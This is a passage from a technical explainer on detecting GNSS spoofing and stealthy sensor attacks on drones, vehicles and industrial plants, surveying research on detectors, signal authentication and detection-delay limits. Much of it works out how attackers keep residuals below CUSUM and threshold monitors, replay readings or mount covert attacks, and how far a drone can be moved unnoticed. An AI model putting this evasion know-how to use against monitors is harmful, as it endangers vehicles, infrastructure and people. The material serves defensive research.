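This check catches a sudden jump in position immediately, since no drone can move 500 metres in a second. However, sensor errors accumulate. An accelerometer that reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × *t*², which is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. With a tolerance of 20 metres, the check would therefore start giving false alarms after about a minute. If the operator widens the tolerance to match the drift, an attacker can move the false position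 away slowly enough to stay within it. A false position that accelerates away at 0.005 metres per second squared, half the sensor's error, will be 900 metres out after ten minutes, which is still within the error that sensor drift could cause.

An autopilot's inertial position estimate drifts, so the autopilot continually corrects it with satellite positions. If a spoofed signal shifts those positions slowly enough, it can pull the estimate along with it.

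In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, Park and Yoo (2026) tested how slowly a false position must move to escape detection. They simulated drones running ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, and moved the false position by 2 to 20 centimetres per second. The autopilot's built-in check never reacted. A separate monitor, which examined the whole sequence of residuals after the flight, detected the spoofing in all 20 runs at every speed tested. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without spoofing, but ten runs are too few to estimate its false alarm rate.

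Slow drifts also take longer to find. For Chen, Zhou and Xue (2026), in *Time series data-driven UAV sensor attack detection*, the main gain was in speed: on a quadcopter, their learned detector needed 39 time steps to notice a drifting sensor attack, where traditional methods needed 119. Against a constant offset, its best F1 score was 99.71 per cent. (The F1 score combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real.)

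The researchers at East Texas A&M University whose work Harrison reports used a public set of 96 real drone flights, 42 normal and 54 with controlled spoofing. Some attacks gave the drone a single false location and others a series of changing ones. The team compared eight models, testing them on 22 whole flights kept out of the training data. The best models had already learned patterns from large collections of other data recorded over time. Given only ten consecutive readings, one of these, Chronos, scored 97.5 per cent on a measure that, like F1, weighs attacks caught against false alarms.

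Holding back whole flights for testing was a good precaution, because neighbouring stretches of one flight are so alike that splitting them between training and testing would have made the test too easy. But 22 flights cover little variety in weather or aircraft, and more than half of the 96 flights involved spoofing. On routine flights, where spoofing is rare, a much smaller share of the alarms would be real. Because the models had no satellite data, they presumably learned how a drone moves when its autopilot reacts to a false position, and a very gentle attack would produce little of that movement. The team worked from recordings and has not yet run the check during a flight.

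### What the steering reveals

If false satellite signals make a self-driving car's reported position drift to the left, the car will steer right to get back into its lane. Its wheels are then turned, but its reported path is straight. Comparing the steering with the reported path can expose this conflict without dead reckoning over long periods.

*GPS-IDS* (Abrar, Yousseef and colleagues, 2024) checks satellite data against a bicycle model of the car, which treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another. The model uses the steering angle to predict how fast the car should move sideways and turn. Machine learning then separates normal from abnormal combinations of predicted motion and satellite data. On recordings from a real test vehicle under spoofing, the system reached an F1 score of up to 94.4 per cent and improved detection time by 56.5 per cent over a detector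 that compared satellite and inertial data. The model assumes that the tyres grip in proportion to a small slip angle, so a skid on ice would also look abnormal.

Steering is weaker evidence of spoofing at sea and in the air, where the water or air also moves. Suppose a ship travelling at 8 metres per second turns by 3 degrees. It will move sideways at about 0.4 metres per second, or 500 metres in 20 minutes. If spoofing makes the chart show the ship still on its original course, the compass will disagree with the chart by 3 degrees. But a sideways current of 0.4 metres per second would cause the same disagreement, so a navigator would have no particular reason to suspect spoofing.

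Software can also forecast a path from recent movement alone. Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Securing GNSS with AI* describes a Chinese system for ArduPilot that learns from five-second stretches of simulated straight flights, turns, climbs and circles. It is meant for cheap farm and delivery drones, since it needs neither an expensive receiver nor a link to the ground. A sudden departure from the forecast would stand out, but a drift of 10 centimetres per second adds only half a metre in five seconds, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary position noise.

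### Clocks and radio signals

The receiver's clock error, the fourth unknown in its equations, provides another check. If a spoofer delays every signal by the same microsecond, the calculated position stays the same, but the calculated clock error jumps by a microsecond, which a good clock would not do. A cheap quartz clock can gain or lose more than 10 nanoseconds every second, so a false time that drifts at that rate would look normal. An atomic clock drifts far less, so it would expose the false time.

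Receivers on sale today often miss much cruder attacks. *GPS Signal Monitoring Report* (Osman, Cooper and Albright, 2026) describes how Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested commercial timing clocks, of the kind that synchronise power grids, at a Homeland Security event in 2025. The organisers combined live signals from a roof antenna with counterfeits and fed both to the clocks by cable. In 23 tests, one of which involved only jamming, the receivers inside the clocks reported spoofing once, for a time jump of one microsecond. They missed a jump roughly ten times as large and a false position 100 kilometres away. Timing clocks normally stay in one place, so a simple check for changes in position would have caught the false position.

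The receivers reported jamming in six of the tests, but none of those six included deliberate jamming, according to the researchers' list of scenarios. In the nine tests that did include it, the receivers never reported it. They may have detected the extra power of the counterfeit signals and misclassified it as jamming. An operator who received such an alarm would have known that something was wrong with the signals but might have looked for the wrong cause. The clocks' manufacturers are now working on their software.

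Shepard and colleagues assess several properties of the signal that a receiver can check. A power meter detects counterfeits strong enough to drown out the genuine signals, but not counterfeits that are only slightly stronger. When the counterfeits are only slightly stronger, the genuine signals still distort the match between the incoming code and the receiver's copy, and the receiver can check for this distortion. Reflections from buildings cause similar distortion, especially when the receiver is moving, so this check risks false alarms in cities.

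The direction a signal comes from is harder to fake. A single spoofer sends all its signals from one place, while genuine signals come from satellites all over the sky. A receiver with two antennas can detect this difference. A related method puts several receivers at known distances from one another on the same vehicle. Under spoofing, they all compute nearly the same position, so the calculated distances between them shrink almost to zero. Both methods add cost, and small drones have little room for extra hardware.

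Oak Ridge has also developed a portable detector, which it says works on the move and even when false and genuine signals are equally strong. A software-defined radio picks up the raw signals and a graphics processor analyses them mathematically in real time, so the detector has no satellite receiver to mislead. The laboratory says that it outperformed industry systems at a recent Homeland Security event, and Austin Albright, who led the team, calls it the best in the world. The announcement gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or description of the mathematics, so outsiders cannot yet judge these claims. Independent results would be valuable because a power meter misses false signals that are as strong as genuine ones.

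### Camera images

A radio transmitter cannot alter a drone camera's view of the ground. *VISAS*, by Davidovich, Nassi and Elovici, tested a simple way to use that view to detect false satellite signals. As a drone moves away from a starting point, its camera image looks less and less like the first image. The software takes one image a second, measures how quickly the similarity falls with distance and predicts how far the drone should have travelled by the next image. It raises an alarm if the satellite positions give a clearly different distance.

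On a commercial drone flying over two urban areas at 50 and 100 metres, the method detected false positions between 1 and 4 metres from the true one, but the drone was moving at only about 4 kilometres per hour, a walking pace. In simulation, the method failed over the lake in Central Park, where images of the water look alike, and its average error was at least 16 times larger there than over the streets of Manhattan. It also performed badly at a tenth of normal daylight.

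The method compares only distances travelled, so a false track of the right length in the wrong direction should go undetected. It also uses the satellite positions at the start of each stretch to learn how images relate to distance, so if those positions are already false, it learns the wrong relation. Matching the camera's view to stored satellite images, or having a person compare the video with a map, avoids both problems because it gives the drone's actual location. The matching software needs images of every place the drone might reach, and snow, floods or shelling make these out of date.

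### Neighbouring vehicles

Drones that fly together can measure the distances between them by radio and compare the results with the positions they report. If two drones' satellite positions are 80 metres apart but the radio measures 50 metres, at least one position is false. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) recommends research on this kind of collective detection.

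The distance check works when the attacker spoofs only some of the group. Park and Yoo show that it fails when the attacker moves every drone's reported position by the same amount in the same direction, because all the distances remain correct. In their simulation, a published cooperative detector raised an alarm in only 1.7 per cent of cases, less than the 5 per cent expected by chance. Tuning the detector would not help, because the measured distances contain no information about where the group as a whole is. The attack is difficult in practice. Earlier theoretical work found that a single spoofer can shift at most nine receivers exactly together, and with more than that the formation becomes distorted and the check works again.

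The group can regain its bearings if a few of its drones have some other source of position, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. If that source drifts, the drift limits what it can detect. Park and Yoo calculate the limit for a flight of length *T* in which spoofing begins at time *t*ₛ and moves the position at a constant speed *v*, while the reference drifts at up to γ:

1. Without spoofing, the reference and the satellite position can disagree by up to γ*T* by the end of the flight, so the alarm threshold has to be at least that high.
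2. The spoofing adds *v*(*T* − *t*ₛ), but if the reference happens to drift the same way, it hides γ*T* of this.
3. An alarm therefore requires *v*(*T* − *t*ₛ) − γ*T* > γ*T*, or *v* > 2γ / (1 − *t*ₛ/*T*).

If spoofing begins a quarter of the way through a flight, the formula gives a slowest detectable speed of 2.67 times the drift. In simulation, the detector needed a speed of 2.66 times the drift plus 1.3 centimetres per second, an addition the researchers attribute to noise. If the reference drifts by 2 centimetres per second, an attacker could therefore move the swarm at up to 6.6 centimetres per second unnoticed, or about 20 metres over the last 300 seconds of a 400-second flight. The formula applies to a detector that uses only the size of the disagreement. In further simulations, a cumulative test still identified when the spoofing began, unless it began at the same time as the drift.

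### Authenticating the signal

All of these checks assess whether a position is plausible. Cryptographic authentication instead tests whether the signal came from a real satellite, so wind, drift and featureless water don't affect the result.

Galileo, the European Union's system, has offered a form of this to civilians since 24 July 2025. Its satellites add a digital signature to the message that carries their orbits and clock data, and a receiver checks the signature with a public key. Many existing receivers need only new software. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that receivers distinguished genuine messages from altered ones in live outdoor trials in Norway. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), every truck and bus newly registered in the EU since December 2025 has had to carry a tachograph (a device that records driving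 times) that can check these signatures.

The signature covers the message but not its arrival time, and a position depends on both. An attacker can therefore record genuine signals and retransmit them after a short delay, which leaves the signature valid but makes the measured distance wrong. Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service is meant to prevent this. It encrypts the code that receivers use to measure distance, so attackers can't generate it. Receivers will download sections of the code in locked form and unlock them with keys that the satellites broadcast later. Internal tests began in December 2025, and the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* gives 2026 as the target for encrypting almost the whole constellation.

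Civilian GPS has no comparable service in operation. In 2012 Shepard and colleagues complained that proposals for one had no dedicated funding. NTS-3, an experimental American satellite now in orbit, carries a scheme called Chimera that authenticates both the orbit data and the distance measurement, according to The Cipher Brief. Inside GNSS reported plans for a year of demonstrations. Galileo's operators also intend to distribute authentication data for GPS messages.

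Armed forces have had encrypted GPS signals for decades. The United States began developing a stronger one, M-code, in 1999, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported for the 2025 fiscal year that full M-code had still not been fielded for operational use. RNTF's *Light at the end of M-code’s tunnel?* (2026) warns that M-code makes receivers harder to spoof but not immune, and that a powerful enough jammer can still block them.

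Authentication also covers the signal only as far as the receiver. It would not detect software that a saboteur had planted between the receiver and the autopilot to pass on a false position. A check against motion or camera images could, because it tests the position that the vehicle actually uses.

### Lima and the Baltic

Ukraine's Lima system jams and spoofs satellite navigation to send Russian drones and missiles off course, and nearby receivers compute that they are in Lima, Peru. When *New York Times* reporters visited the system in November 2026, the company spokesman whose car they were following near Kyiv had to pull over because his navigation showed him in Peru. RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (2026), which introduces their article, says that Lima apparently counters many of Russia's best weapons, but warns that reporters misunderstand such systems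 and that governments at war spread misinformation.

A jump from Kyiv to Peru would fail every plausibility check in this section, and the driver noticed it at once. Such an obvious false signal can still work against a weapon, because detecting it does not reveal the weapon's true position. If the weapon has no other way to navigate, the false signal harms it about as much as jamming, even when detected. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for alternatives to satellite navigation, points out that a much stronger ground-based radio signal is available over Ukraine and that many Russian weapons seem not to use it.

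The false signals that have sent Ukrainian drones into NATO territory must have been more believable, since the drones kept flying. One struck an oil depot in Latvia on 7 May 2026 and exploded. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down another, believed to be Ukrainian, over Estonia. Livingstone attributes such diversions to Russian spoofing, which fits both cases, but a jammed drone that had lost its position could have ended up in the same places.

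Operators often have no data link to a drone on a long flight over enemy territory. Jamming also cuts radio links, which a UN disarmament researcher quoted by Gaur calls one of the key justifications for having drones navigate by AI. Before launch, an operator could look up reports of interference along the route. But according to Livingstone, interference spikes whenever Ukrainian drones fly towards Russian targets, so a lack of reports before take-off is little evidence that the route will stay clear. After launch, an operator without a link can only check whether an explosion follows at the expected time. If none does, the drone may have been diverted, but it may equally have crashed or been shot down. The first reliable sign of a diversion would probably come from someone else's radar or the news.

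A data link carrying only the drone's computed position might not have helped, just as the yacht's chart did not help its crew. The compass heading would have been more useful. For a drone flying at 40 metres per second, a heading 20 degrees off the planned track implies a crosswind of about 14 metres per second, which the operator could compare with the forecast. Software on board could make the same comparison without any link if someone had loaded the forecast before take-off.

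## Attacks that imitate normal behaviour

An attacker who knows what a monitor expects can do harm while keeping the readings within the expected range. Every alarm rule has to tolerate some deviation, or noise would set it off constantly, so small deliberate changes can go undetected. *Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems* classifies attackers by three resources: what they know about the system, which of its data they can read, and which of its signals they can disrupt. A shortage of one does not always stop an attacker, since someone who can't predict normal readings may still be able to copy them.

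### Replayed readings

In a replay attack, the attacker records readings from a system while it runs normally and later sends them to the monitor in place of the live readings. Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, used this method. Analysts who examined its code found that it recorded normal readings and fed them to the plant's monitoring software while it ran the centrifuges at damaging speeds.

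A replayed recording of genuine sensor data has noise of the right size and no suspicious pattern. In steady operation it should pass a stateless limit, CUSUM and the randomness tests of Bonczek and colleagues. The attacker needs no model of the plant. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), a paper on flight control under sensor attacks, gives replay as an example of an attack that defeats a monitor that checks each sensor separately.

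Replay attacks work best on systems whose readings change little. A centrifuge holds the same speed for long periods, so one minute's readings look much like the next. On a drone, a recording of straight flight would be convincing only until the autopilot commanded a turn. A model that includes the commands would then predict a turn, and the residuals would grow within seconds. An autoregressive model would raise no alarm because it does not use the commands.

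### Attacks that leave no trace in the readings

An attacker who can alter both the commands and the readings, and who has a good model of the plant, can avoid this weakness. Smith (2011), in *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems*, calls this a covert attack. The controller sends a command *u*, and the attacker adds a command *ν* of their own. The attacker then uses the model to calculate how *ν* will change the readings, and subtracts that change before the readings reach the controller. If *P* is the plant's true response to commands and Π is the attacker's model of it, the controller receives

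*P*(*u* + *ν*) − Π*ν* = *Pu* + (*P* − Π)*ν*

If the model is perfect, Π equals *P* and the last term is zero. The controller then receives exactly the readings it would have received without the attack, including the usual noise and disturbances. The calculation is valid only for a linear plant, but the attacker doesn't need to know how the controller works.

Smith simulated the attack on two connected irrigation canals. The attacker lowered the water in the first canal by 10 centimetres. When the operator later raised the target level from 64 to 94 centimetres, the reported level rose to 94 but the real one only to 84, a difference that a measuring stick in the canal would have shown. The only trace in the readings was a 3-centimetre deviation in the second canal, which lasted ten minutes at the start of the attack. Smith expected noise to hide it.

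Smith argues that the attacker's model need not be perfect, as long as its error is within the margin the controller's designers allowed for. With an error that small, the plant should stay under control, but a monitor with a more accurate model than the attacker's might still detect the remaining term, (*P* − Π)*ν*.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a general condition for linear systems. An attack is undetectable if the readings it produces are the same as the system could have produced without an attack, had it started from some other state:

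*y*(*x*₁, *a*, *t*) = *y*(*x*₂, 0, *t*) at every time *t*

Here *y* is the full set of readings, *x*₁ is the true starting state, *a* is the attack, and *x*₂ is any possible starting state. The zero means no attack. No monitor that relies on these readings and a model of the system can tell the two cases apart.

Suppose a monitor receives only a drone's commands and satellite positions, and does not know how fast the drone was moving at the start. A spoofer makes the reported position drift east at 1 metre per second from the first reading. If we ignore air resistance, the reported positions exactly match those of a genuine drone that started with an extra 1 metre per second of eastward speed, so the monitor cannot tell the two cases apart. Adding a speed sensor that the attacker cannot reach would expose the spoofing, because the speed and position readings together would no longer match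 a genuine flight.

Pasqualetti and colleagues show that a monitor that only compares readings taken at the same moment cannot detect any attack that changes the physical system without tampering with the sensors. If someone drains a tank, its level and pressure readings will still be consistent with each other. A monitor that also checks how readings change over time is much harder to evade, because the attack has to fit the system's dynamics at every instant. Undetected attacks are still possible in some systems, and Pasqualetti and colleagues designed one that steals water from a reservoir in a simulated city water network.

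Identifying the compromised parts is harder than detecting an attack. To identify every possible attack on two parts, a monitor must be able to detect every possible attack on four. Otherwise, an attack on one pair could produce the same readings as an attack on another pair.

Pasqualetti and colleagues also considered monitors that add a secret test signal to the commands. This exposes a replay attack, because the recording contains no response to the new signal. But in a linear system the response to the test signal is added to the effects of the attack without changing them, so an attack that satisfies the equation remains undetectable.

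These results assume a linear system and an attacker who knows its structure, parameters and complete state at all times. Few real attackers know that much, and a drone is not exactly linear. The results therefore show limits on what a monitor can guarantee, but are little help in estimating how often such attacks would succeed. An attacker who has an imperfect model, or access to only some of the signals, will usually leave residuals and must keep them small to avoid detection.

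### Drift that stays within the limit

The simplest way for an attacker to keep residuals small is to introduce the error slowly. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) reports that, under a slow drift, detectors based on residuals raise no alarm until the accumulated error is large enough to affect the estimate of a drone's state.

How far the drift can go depends on the test. The drone from the earlier examples checks its position once a second, using either a stateless test with a limit of 6 metres or a CUSUM test with *b* set to 2 metres and a threshold of 10. As a worst case, suppose that the software starts each prediction from the last reported position and the attacker can calculate the prediction exactly.

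Under the stateless limit, the attacker can report a position 6 metres east of the prediction at every check. The software accepts it and starts the next prediction from there, so the attacker can add another 6 metres. After 100 checks, the reported position is 600 metres from where it should be.

Under CUSUM, the attacker can use up the threshold only once. The first false position can be 12 metres out, which brings the sum to exactly 10. From then on, any residual above 2 metres would trigger the alarm. Over 100 checks this comes to 12 + 99 × 2 = 210 metres. (The filter in the earlier example moved its estimate by only a third of each residual, which would reduce both totals to about a third.)

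CUSUM's advantage grows when the operator wants fewer false alarms. If the operator raises the stateless limit to 9 metres and the CUSUM threshold to 20 metres, an undetected attacker can shift the position by 900 metres under the stateless limit but only 220 metres under CUSUM. Raising the CUSUM threshold adds 10 metres to the possible shift only once.

Both tests limit how fast the reported position can drift, but not how far, because each compares a reading with a prediction that already includes all the earlier errors. A position estimate from a camera that recognises landmarks doesn't include those errors. If the camera's position estimate is always accurate to within 20 metres, and an alarm sounds whenever the satellite position differs from it by more than 30 metres, the satellite position can never be more than 50 metres out without an alarm, however long the flight lasts. An independent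 reference is therefore valuable, provided that the attacker can't falsify it too and that it doesn't drift itself.

### Measuring damage instead of detections

An attacker who knows a detector's test and threshold can stay below the threshold, so every detector has a detection rate of zero against such an attacker. If the operator lowers the threshold, the attacker makes the attack gentler. Urbina and colleagues therefore compare detectors by how much damage an undetected attacker can do. They plot the greatest deviation the attacker can cause per unit of time against the mean time between false alarms. A detector is better if it limits the attacker to a smaller deviation for the same mean time between false alarms.

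By this measure, the drone's stateless limit allows 6 metres per second, with a false alarm about every six minutes. CUSUM is better on both counts, allowing 2.1 metres per second with a false alarm roughly every 17 minutes.

Urbina and colleagues applied the metric in three settings, because each has a different weakness. Recordings from a working plant give realistic false alarms, but researchers can't run test attacks on the plant. A testbed allows attacks that don't damage the equipment or endanger anyone. A simulation allows any attack, but its false alarms are less realistic.

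In the testbed, the attacker tried to overflow a water tank by reporting a level that rose more slowly than the real one. The controller closed the inlet when the reported level reached 0.8 metres, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 metres, so the attacker had to hide a difference of 0.3 metres. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each. With the stateless test, a lot of water could spill unless they set the threshold so low that it caused many false alarms. With the stateful test, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented a spill.

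The stateful test also did better on the recordings from the working water facility. Raising its threshold made little difference to the attacker, for the same reason as in the drone example. The researchers found 4,310 pairs of signals that rose and fell together to a significant degree. Using a closely related second signal to help predict the first reduced the deviation the attacker could cause, assuming the attacker had compromised only one of the two.

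The third setting was a simulated power grid, which had to keep its frequency near 60 hertz. The stateful test again allowed less damage, except at thresholds so low that false alarms came every two or three seconds. The choice of controller also mattered. With a proportional controller, which responds only to the current error, an attacker who had taken over the actuators could hold the frequency well away from 60 hertz. A proportional-integral controller also responds to the error accumulated over time, so it corrected more strongly the longer the deviation lasted. The detector's model included these corrections and predicted that the frequency would return to normal, so to stay undetected the attacker had to reduce the attack and eventually stop it.

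Even with integral control, the attacker could cause a large deviation for a short time, and a sudden change of more than 0.5 hertz can permanently damage generators. Integral control also does not protect against false sensor readings, because the controller corrects the false value instead of the real one. Running several such controllers in parallel can make a grid unstable.

Sensor attacks are also easier to hide than actuator attacks, because the attacker can choose the exact reading that stays below the detection threshold and doesn't have to predict how the plant will respond. Urbina and colleagues gave their simulated attacker perfect knowledge of future electricity demand, which not even the grid's controller has. A real attacker would have to stay further below the threshold and would probably do less damage.

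### Stealthy attacks on drones and rovers

Choi and colleagues assumed that an outsider would know too little about a drone to avoid causing obvious errors. Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019), in *Out of Control*, tested whether an attacker could learn enough to avoid such errors. They designed three types of attack, and detectors based on control models missed all three. Their longer article, *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques* (2020), covers eight vehicles, three of them real. Recordings of five to seven missions were enough to reconstruct a model of each vehicle, and the researchers estimated the detector's limits from its behaviour.

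The first type of attack added small errors to the position and rotation readings. It took the real drones 11 to 15 metres off course on average over a 50-metre mission, and a real rover 11.2 metres off over 35 metres. In simulation, it took a drone up to 160 metres off over 5 kilometres. Each time the control-invariant detector restarted its sum, the attacker could add more error before triggering an alarm.

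The second type of attack repeatedly delayed the sensor readings for short periods. Missions took 30 to 35 per cent longer for the real drones and 65 per cent longer for the rover. The vehicles still arrived, so an operator might have blamed the wind or a weak battery.

The third type of attack struck when a drone switched flight modes, such as from cruising to landing. The models fitted the drone's behaviour poorly during these switches, with errors of up to 14 degrees, so the detector had to tolerate larger deviations. Under this attack, a 150-gram drone crashed on four of five landings, and a 2-kilogram drone crashed on two of five with each of two autopilots.

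According to Dash and colleagues, the thresholds were loose because the autopilots adjusted their own settings during flight, while the detectors' models stayed fixed. This suggests that a better model would help, which supports Quinonez and colleagues' case for *SAVIOR*'s more detailed equations. However, the attacks relied on malicious software libraries on the vehicles, so the results do not show that someone with only a radio transmitter could do the same.

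### Replies from defenders

Bonczek and colleagues calculated how much their randomness tests restrict an attacker who knows about them. To pass the signed-rank test, the attacker has to balance each large residual on one side with many small ones on the other, because small residuals have low ranks. Over a long window, the attacker can push the residual to the limit on only about 29 per cent of checks. For the drone with the 6-metre stateless limit, this would reduce the drift over 100 checks from 600 metres to about 175. Adding the test to CUSUM would help much less, because the attacker could make up for the small residuals with larger ones in between.

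More recent work tries to limit the harm from attacks that the detector misses or catches late. *ARMOR* (2025) describes a drone controller that learns to recognise gradual trends in false sensor data. In tests with satellite-position errors that grew steadily or in steps, a drone using this controller succeeded more often and drifted less than one using either of two other controllers. Both kinds of error followed a simple formula, so the tests show little about how the controller would handle an attacker who adapts to it.

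*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) combines statistical interpretation of alarms with active learning to link detection to recovery. The method outperformed existing ones most clearly in long attacks and attacks on several sensors, where methods that relied on a filter's own predictions did worse. It has so far been tested only on a simulated cart balancing a pole, and aerial and ground vehicles are the proposed next step.

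An attacker who changes an industrial robot's program or settings can make it move wrongly while its logs appear normal. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) therefore checks the robot's movements separately with an overhead camera, using a model trained only on recordings of normal operation.

Most operators can't check every source independently, so they have to choose which to check first. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for making that choice. For any group of sensors an attacker might control, it measures the least evidence the attacker must leave in the detector for each unit of harm. A low score means the attacker can do a lot of harm with little risk of an alarm.

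The researchers tested the score on recordings from a hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. Software used these recordings to judge the condition of a cooler, a valve, a pump and an accumulator. The detector caught 82.8 per cent of random errors in single channels. But in 64.7 per cent of the combinations of sensors and components they examined, an attacker could change the software's judgement with almost no effect on the detector, at least for small changes. Random errors are therefore a poor test of how a detector would perform against a deliberate attack.

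The harm done by false readings could also depend on which component was being assessed. False readings from one temperature sensor and one vibration sensor barely affected the assessment of the cooler, but had about 160 times as much effect on the assessment of the accumulator.

When the researchers used the score to choose ten cases to check, they found a median of four in which an attack succeeded without an alarm, compared with none when they chose at random. They also found four using a simpler ranking, based only on how strongly each group of sensors affected the result. The score's main advantage is that it shows which changes the detector would miss. In a second test, on crop-yield predictions from five data sources, 6 of the 31 combinations of sources allowed an attacker to change the prediction without an alarm. Adding a direct check on fertiliser use reduced this to two, and adding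 a check on the area planted reduced it to zero.

### The time that detection gains

A detector can slow down an attacker who wants to avoid detection, even if it never raises an alarm. In the water-treatment testbed, damage began below a pH of 5. Urbina and colleagues found that an undetected attacker needed more than five minutes to reach that level against a detector using the best nonlinear model, compared with less than three against one using a linear model, though no model could prevent the damage indefinitely.

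The extra time is useful only if something else can reveal or interrupt the attack. Suppose a drone must stay within 500 metres of its route, and its operator can occasionally check its position against landmarks. Under the stateless limit, an undetected attacker could move the drone 500 metres in about 83 seconds, so the operator would need about 15 checks on a 20-minute flight. Under CUSUM, the same deviation would take about four minutes, so the operator would need about five.

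## How predictability affects what can be detected

The better an operator can predict a system, the fewer observations it takes to show that someone has interfered with it. Statisticians can quantify this relationship, and the resulting limit applies to every alarm rule, including the stateless and CUSUM tests. But predictability also helps an enemy anticipate where a drone will be next.

### Weighing two hypotheses

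Detection means deciding whether the system is normal or compromised. An observation is evidence if it is more likely under one of these hypotheses than under the other. For the drone whose position residuals scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 2 metres, suppose spoofing adds a constant 1 metre east to the usual noise. A residual of 3 metres east is about 1.9 times as likely under spoofing as in normal flight, and a residual of 1 metre west is about 0.7 times as likely.

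If the residuals are independent, these ratios multiply from one check to the next, so their logarithms add up. For a residual *r*, a bias μ and a standard deviation σ, the logarithm is

ln(*p*₁(*r*) / *p*₀(*r*)) = μ(*r* − μ/2) / σ²

Here *p*₁ is the probability density of the residual under spoofing and *p*₀ is its density in normal flight. Evidence is measured in nats, and each nat in favour of spoofing multiplies the odds of spoofing against normal flight by *e*, or about 2.7.

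In the 1940s Abraham Wald proposed a test that adds up these logarithms until the total crosses an upper or a lower threshold, then accepts the corresponding hypothesis. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains that, for independent observations that all follow the same distribution, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Wald's test assumes that the system has been either normal or compromised from the start, but a monitor also has to allow for an attack that begins mid-flight. CUSUM does this by never letting its total fall below zero.

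The Kullback-Leibler divergence, *D*, is the average evidence that one observation of a compromised system gives against the hypothesis that it is normal:

*D* = average of ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀), taken over the observations a compromised system produces

It is zero if a compromised system produces exactly the same distribution of observations as a normal one. For a constant bias in normally distributed noise, it works out as

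*D* = μ² / (2σ²)

A bias of 1 metre therefore gives 0.125 nats per check with 2 metres of noise, and about 0.031 nats with 4 metres.

### How long detection takes

Gary Lorden, a statistician at Caltech, derived a limit on how quickly any detector can react. If γ is the mean number of checks between false alarms, then

detection delay ≈ ln γ / *D*

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies this theory to language model errors, explains the formula by noting that each observation supplies *D* nats on average, and an alarm that is rarely false needs ln γ nats.

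If the operator accepts one false alarm per 100,000 checks, or about one a day at one check per second, the alarm needs ln 100,000, or about 11.5 nats, of evidence before it sounds. The 1-metre bias provides that much in about 92 checks with 2 metres of noise, and in about 368 checks with 4 metres. Doubling the noise therefore quadruples the delay, from about a minute and a half to about six minutes.

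Reducing false alarms from one per 100,000 checks to one per million adds only about 18 checks to the detection delay with 2 metres of noise, and about 74 with 4 metres.

The noise in this formula is the observer's prediction error, so two observers of the same drone can have different delays. An operator whose software has live wind data may predict the drone's position to within 2 metres, while a colleague without that data may predict it only to within 4.

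The formula describes the best possible test, and a poorly chosen test can do far worse. The CUSUM test in the earlier examples would seldom detect a 1-metre bias, because it used only the size of each residual and subtracted 2 metres from it. The best CUSUM for this case keeps the sign of the residual and subtracts half a metre.

Lorden's result rests on several assumptions:

- **Independent observations.** A gust that pushes the drone for ten seconds affects ten residuals at once, so they carry less evidence than ten separate ones.
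- **Known distributions that stay fixed.** The detector has to know what normal residuals look like and what the attack will do to them. If it knows the size of the bias but not whether it will be to the east or the west, it can run one test for each direction. Keeping the overall number of false alarms the same then costs about six more checks with 2 metres of noise.
- **A worst-case delay.** Lorden's delay is an average over the noise after the attack begins, but it assumes the least favourable starting time and earlier readings. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same limit for a milder measure, which averages over the earlier readings.
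- **A long time between false alarms.** The formula becomes exact only as γ grows without limit.

The last assumption matters for the drone. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study a more precise approximation, which they prove exact in the limit of very small changes. It gives a delay of about 67 checks instead of 92, and about 226 instead of 368 when the noise is doubled. Doubling the noise therefore multiplies the delay by 3.3, so the factor of four is a rule of thumb.

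The paper is mainly about an attacker who knows how often the operator accepts false alarms and chooses the size of the bias accordingly. The detection delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, the average time between false alarms, when the bias is fixed, but it can grow in proportion to γ against this attacker, which makes the detector nearly useless. For the drone with 2 metres of noise and one false alarm per 100,000 checks, the paper's formulas give a bias of about 9 millimetres. The best test would take about 46,000 checks to detect it, almost half the average time between false alarms.

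Even a 9-millimetre bias can cause a large error, because the drone's filter adds a third of each residual to its position estimate and carries it into the next prediction. By the average time of detection, a 1-metre bias would have shifted the estimate by about 22 metres and the 9-millimetre bias by about 140 metres. The smaller bias would take 13 hours to do this, though, and could shift the estimate by less than 4 metres in a 20-minute flight. Short missions are therefore a good defence against very small biases.

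### A patrol with a choice of routes

The same reasoning applies to choices. Suppose a patrol drone always takes route A unless it has been hijacked. If a hijacker sends it down route B, that single departure reveals the hijacking.

Now suppose the drone picks at random among four routes, A to D, with equal probability, and the hijacker always sends it down B. A normal drone takes B on a quarter of its trips, so each trip down B is only four times as likely if the drone has been hijacked. Five such trips in a row are 4⁵, or 1,024, times as likely. If the operator initially put the chance of a hijacking at one in 1,000, it would now be about one in two.

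This calculation assumes the operator already suspected that a hijacker would prefer route B. If the hijacker was equally likely to prefer any of the four routes, the first trip is no evidence of a hijacking, and five identical trips are only 256 times more likely under a hijacking.

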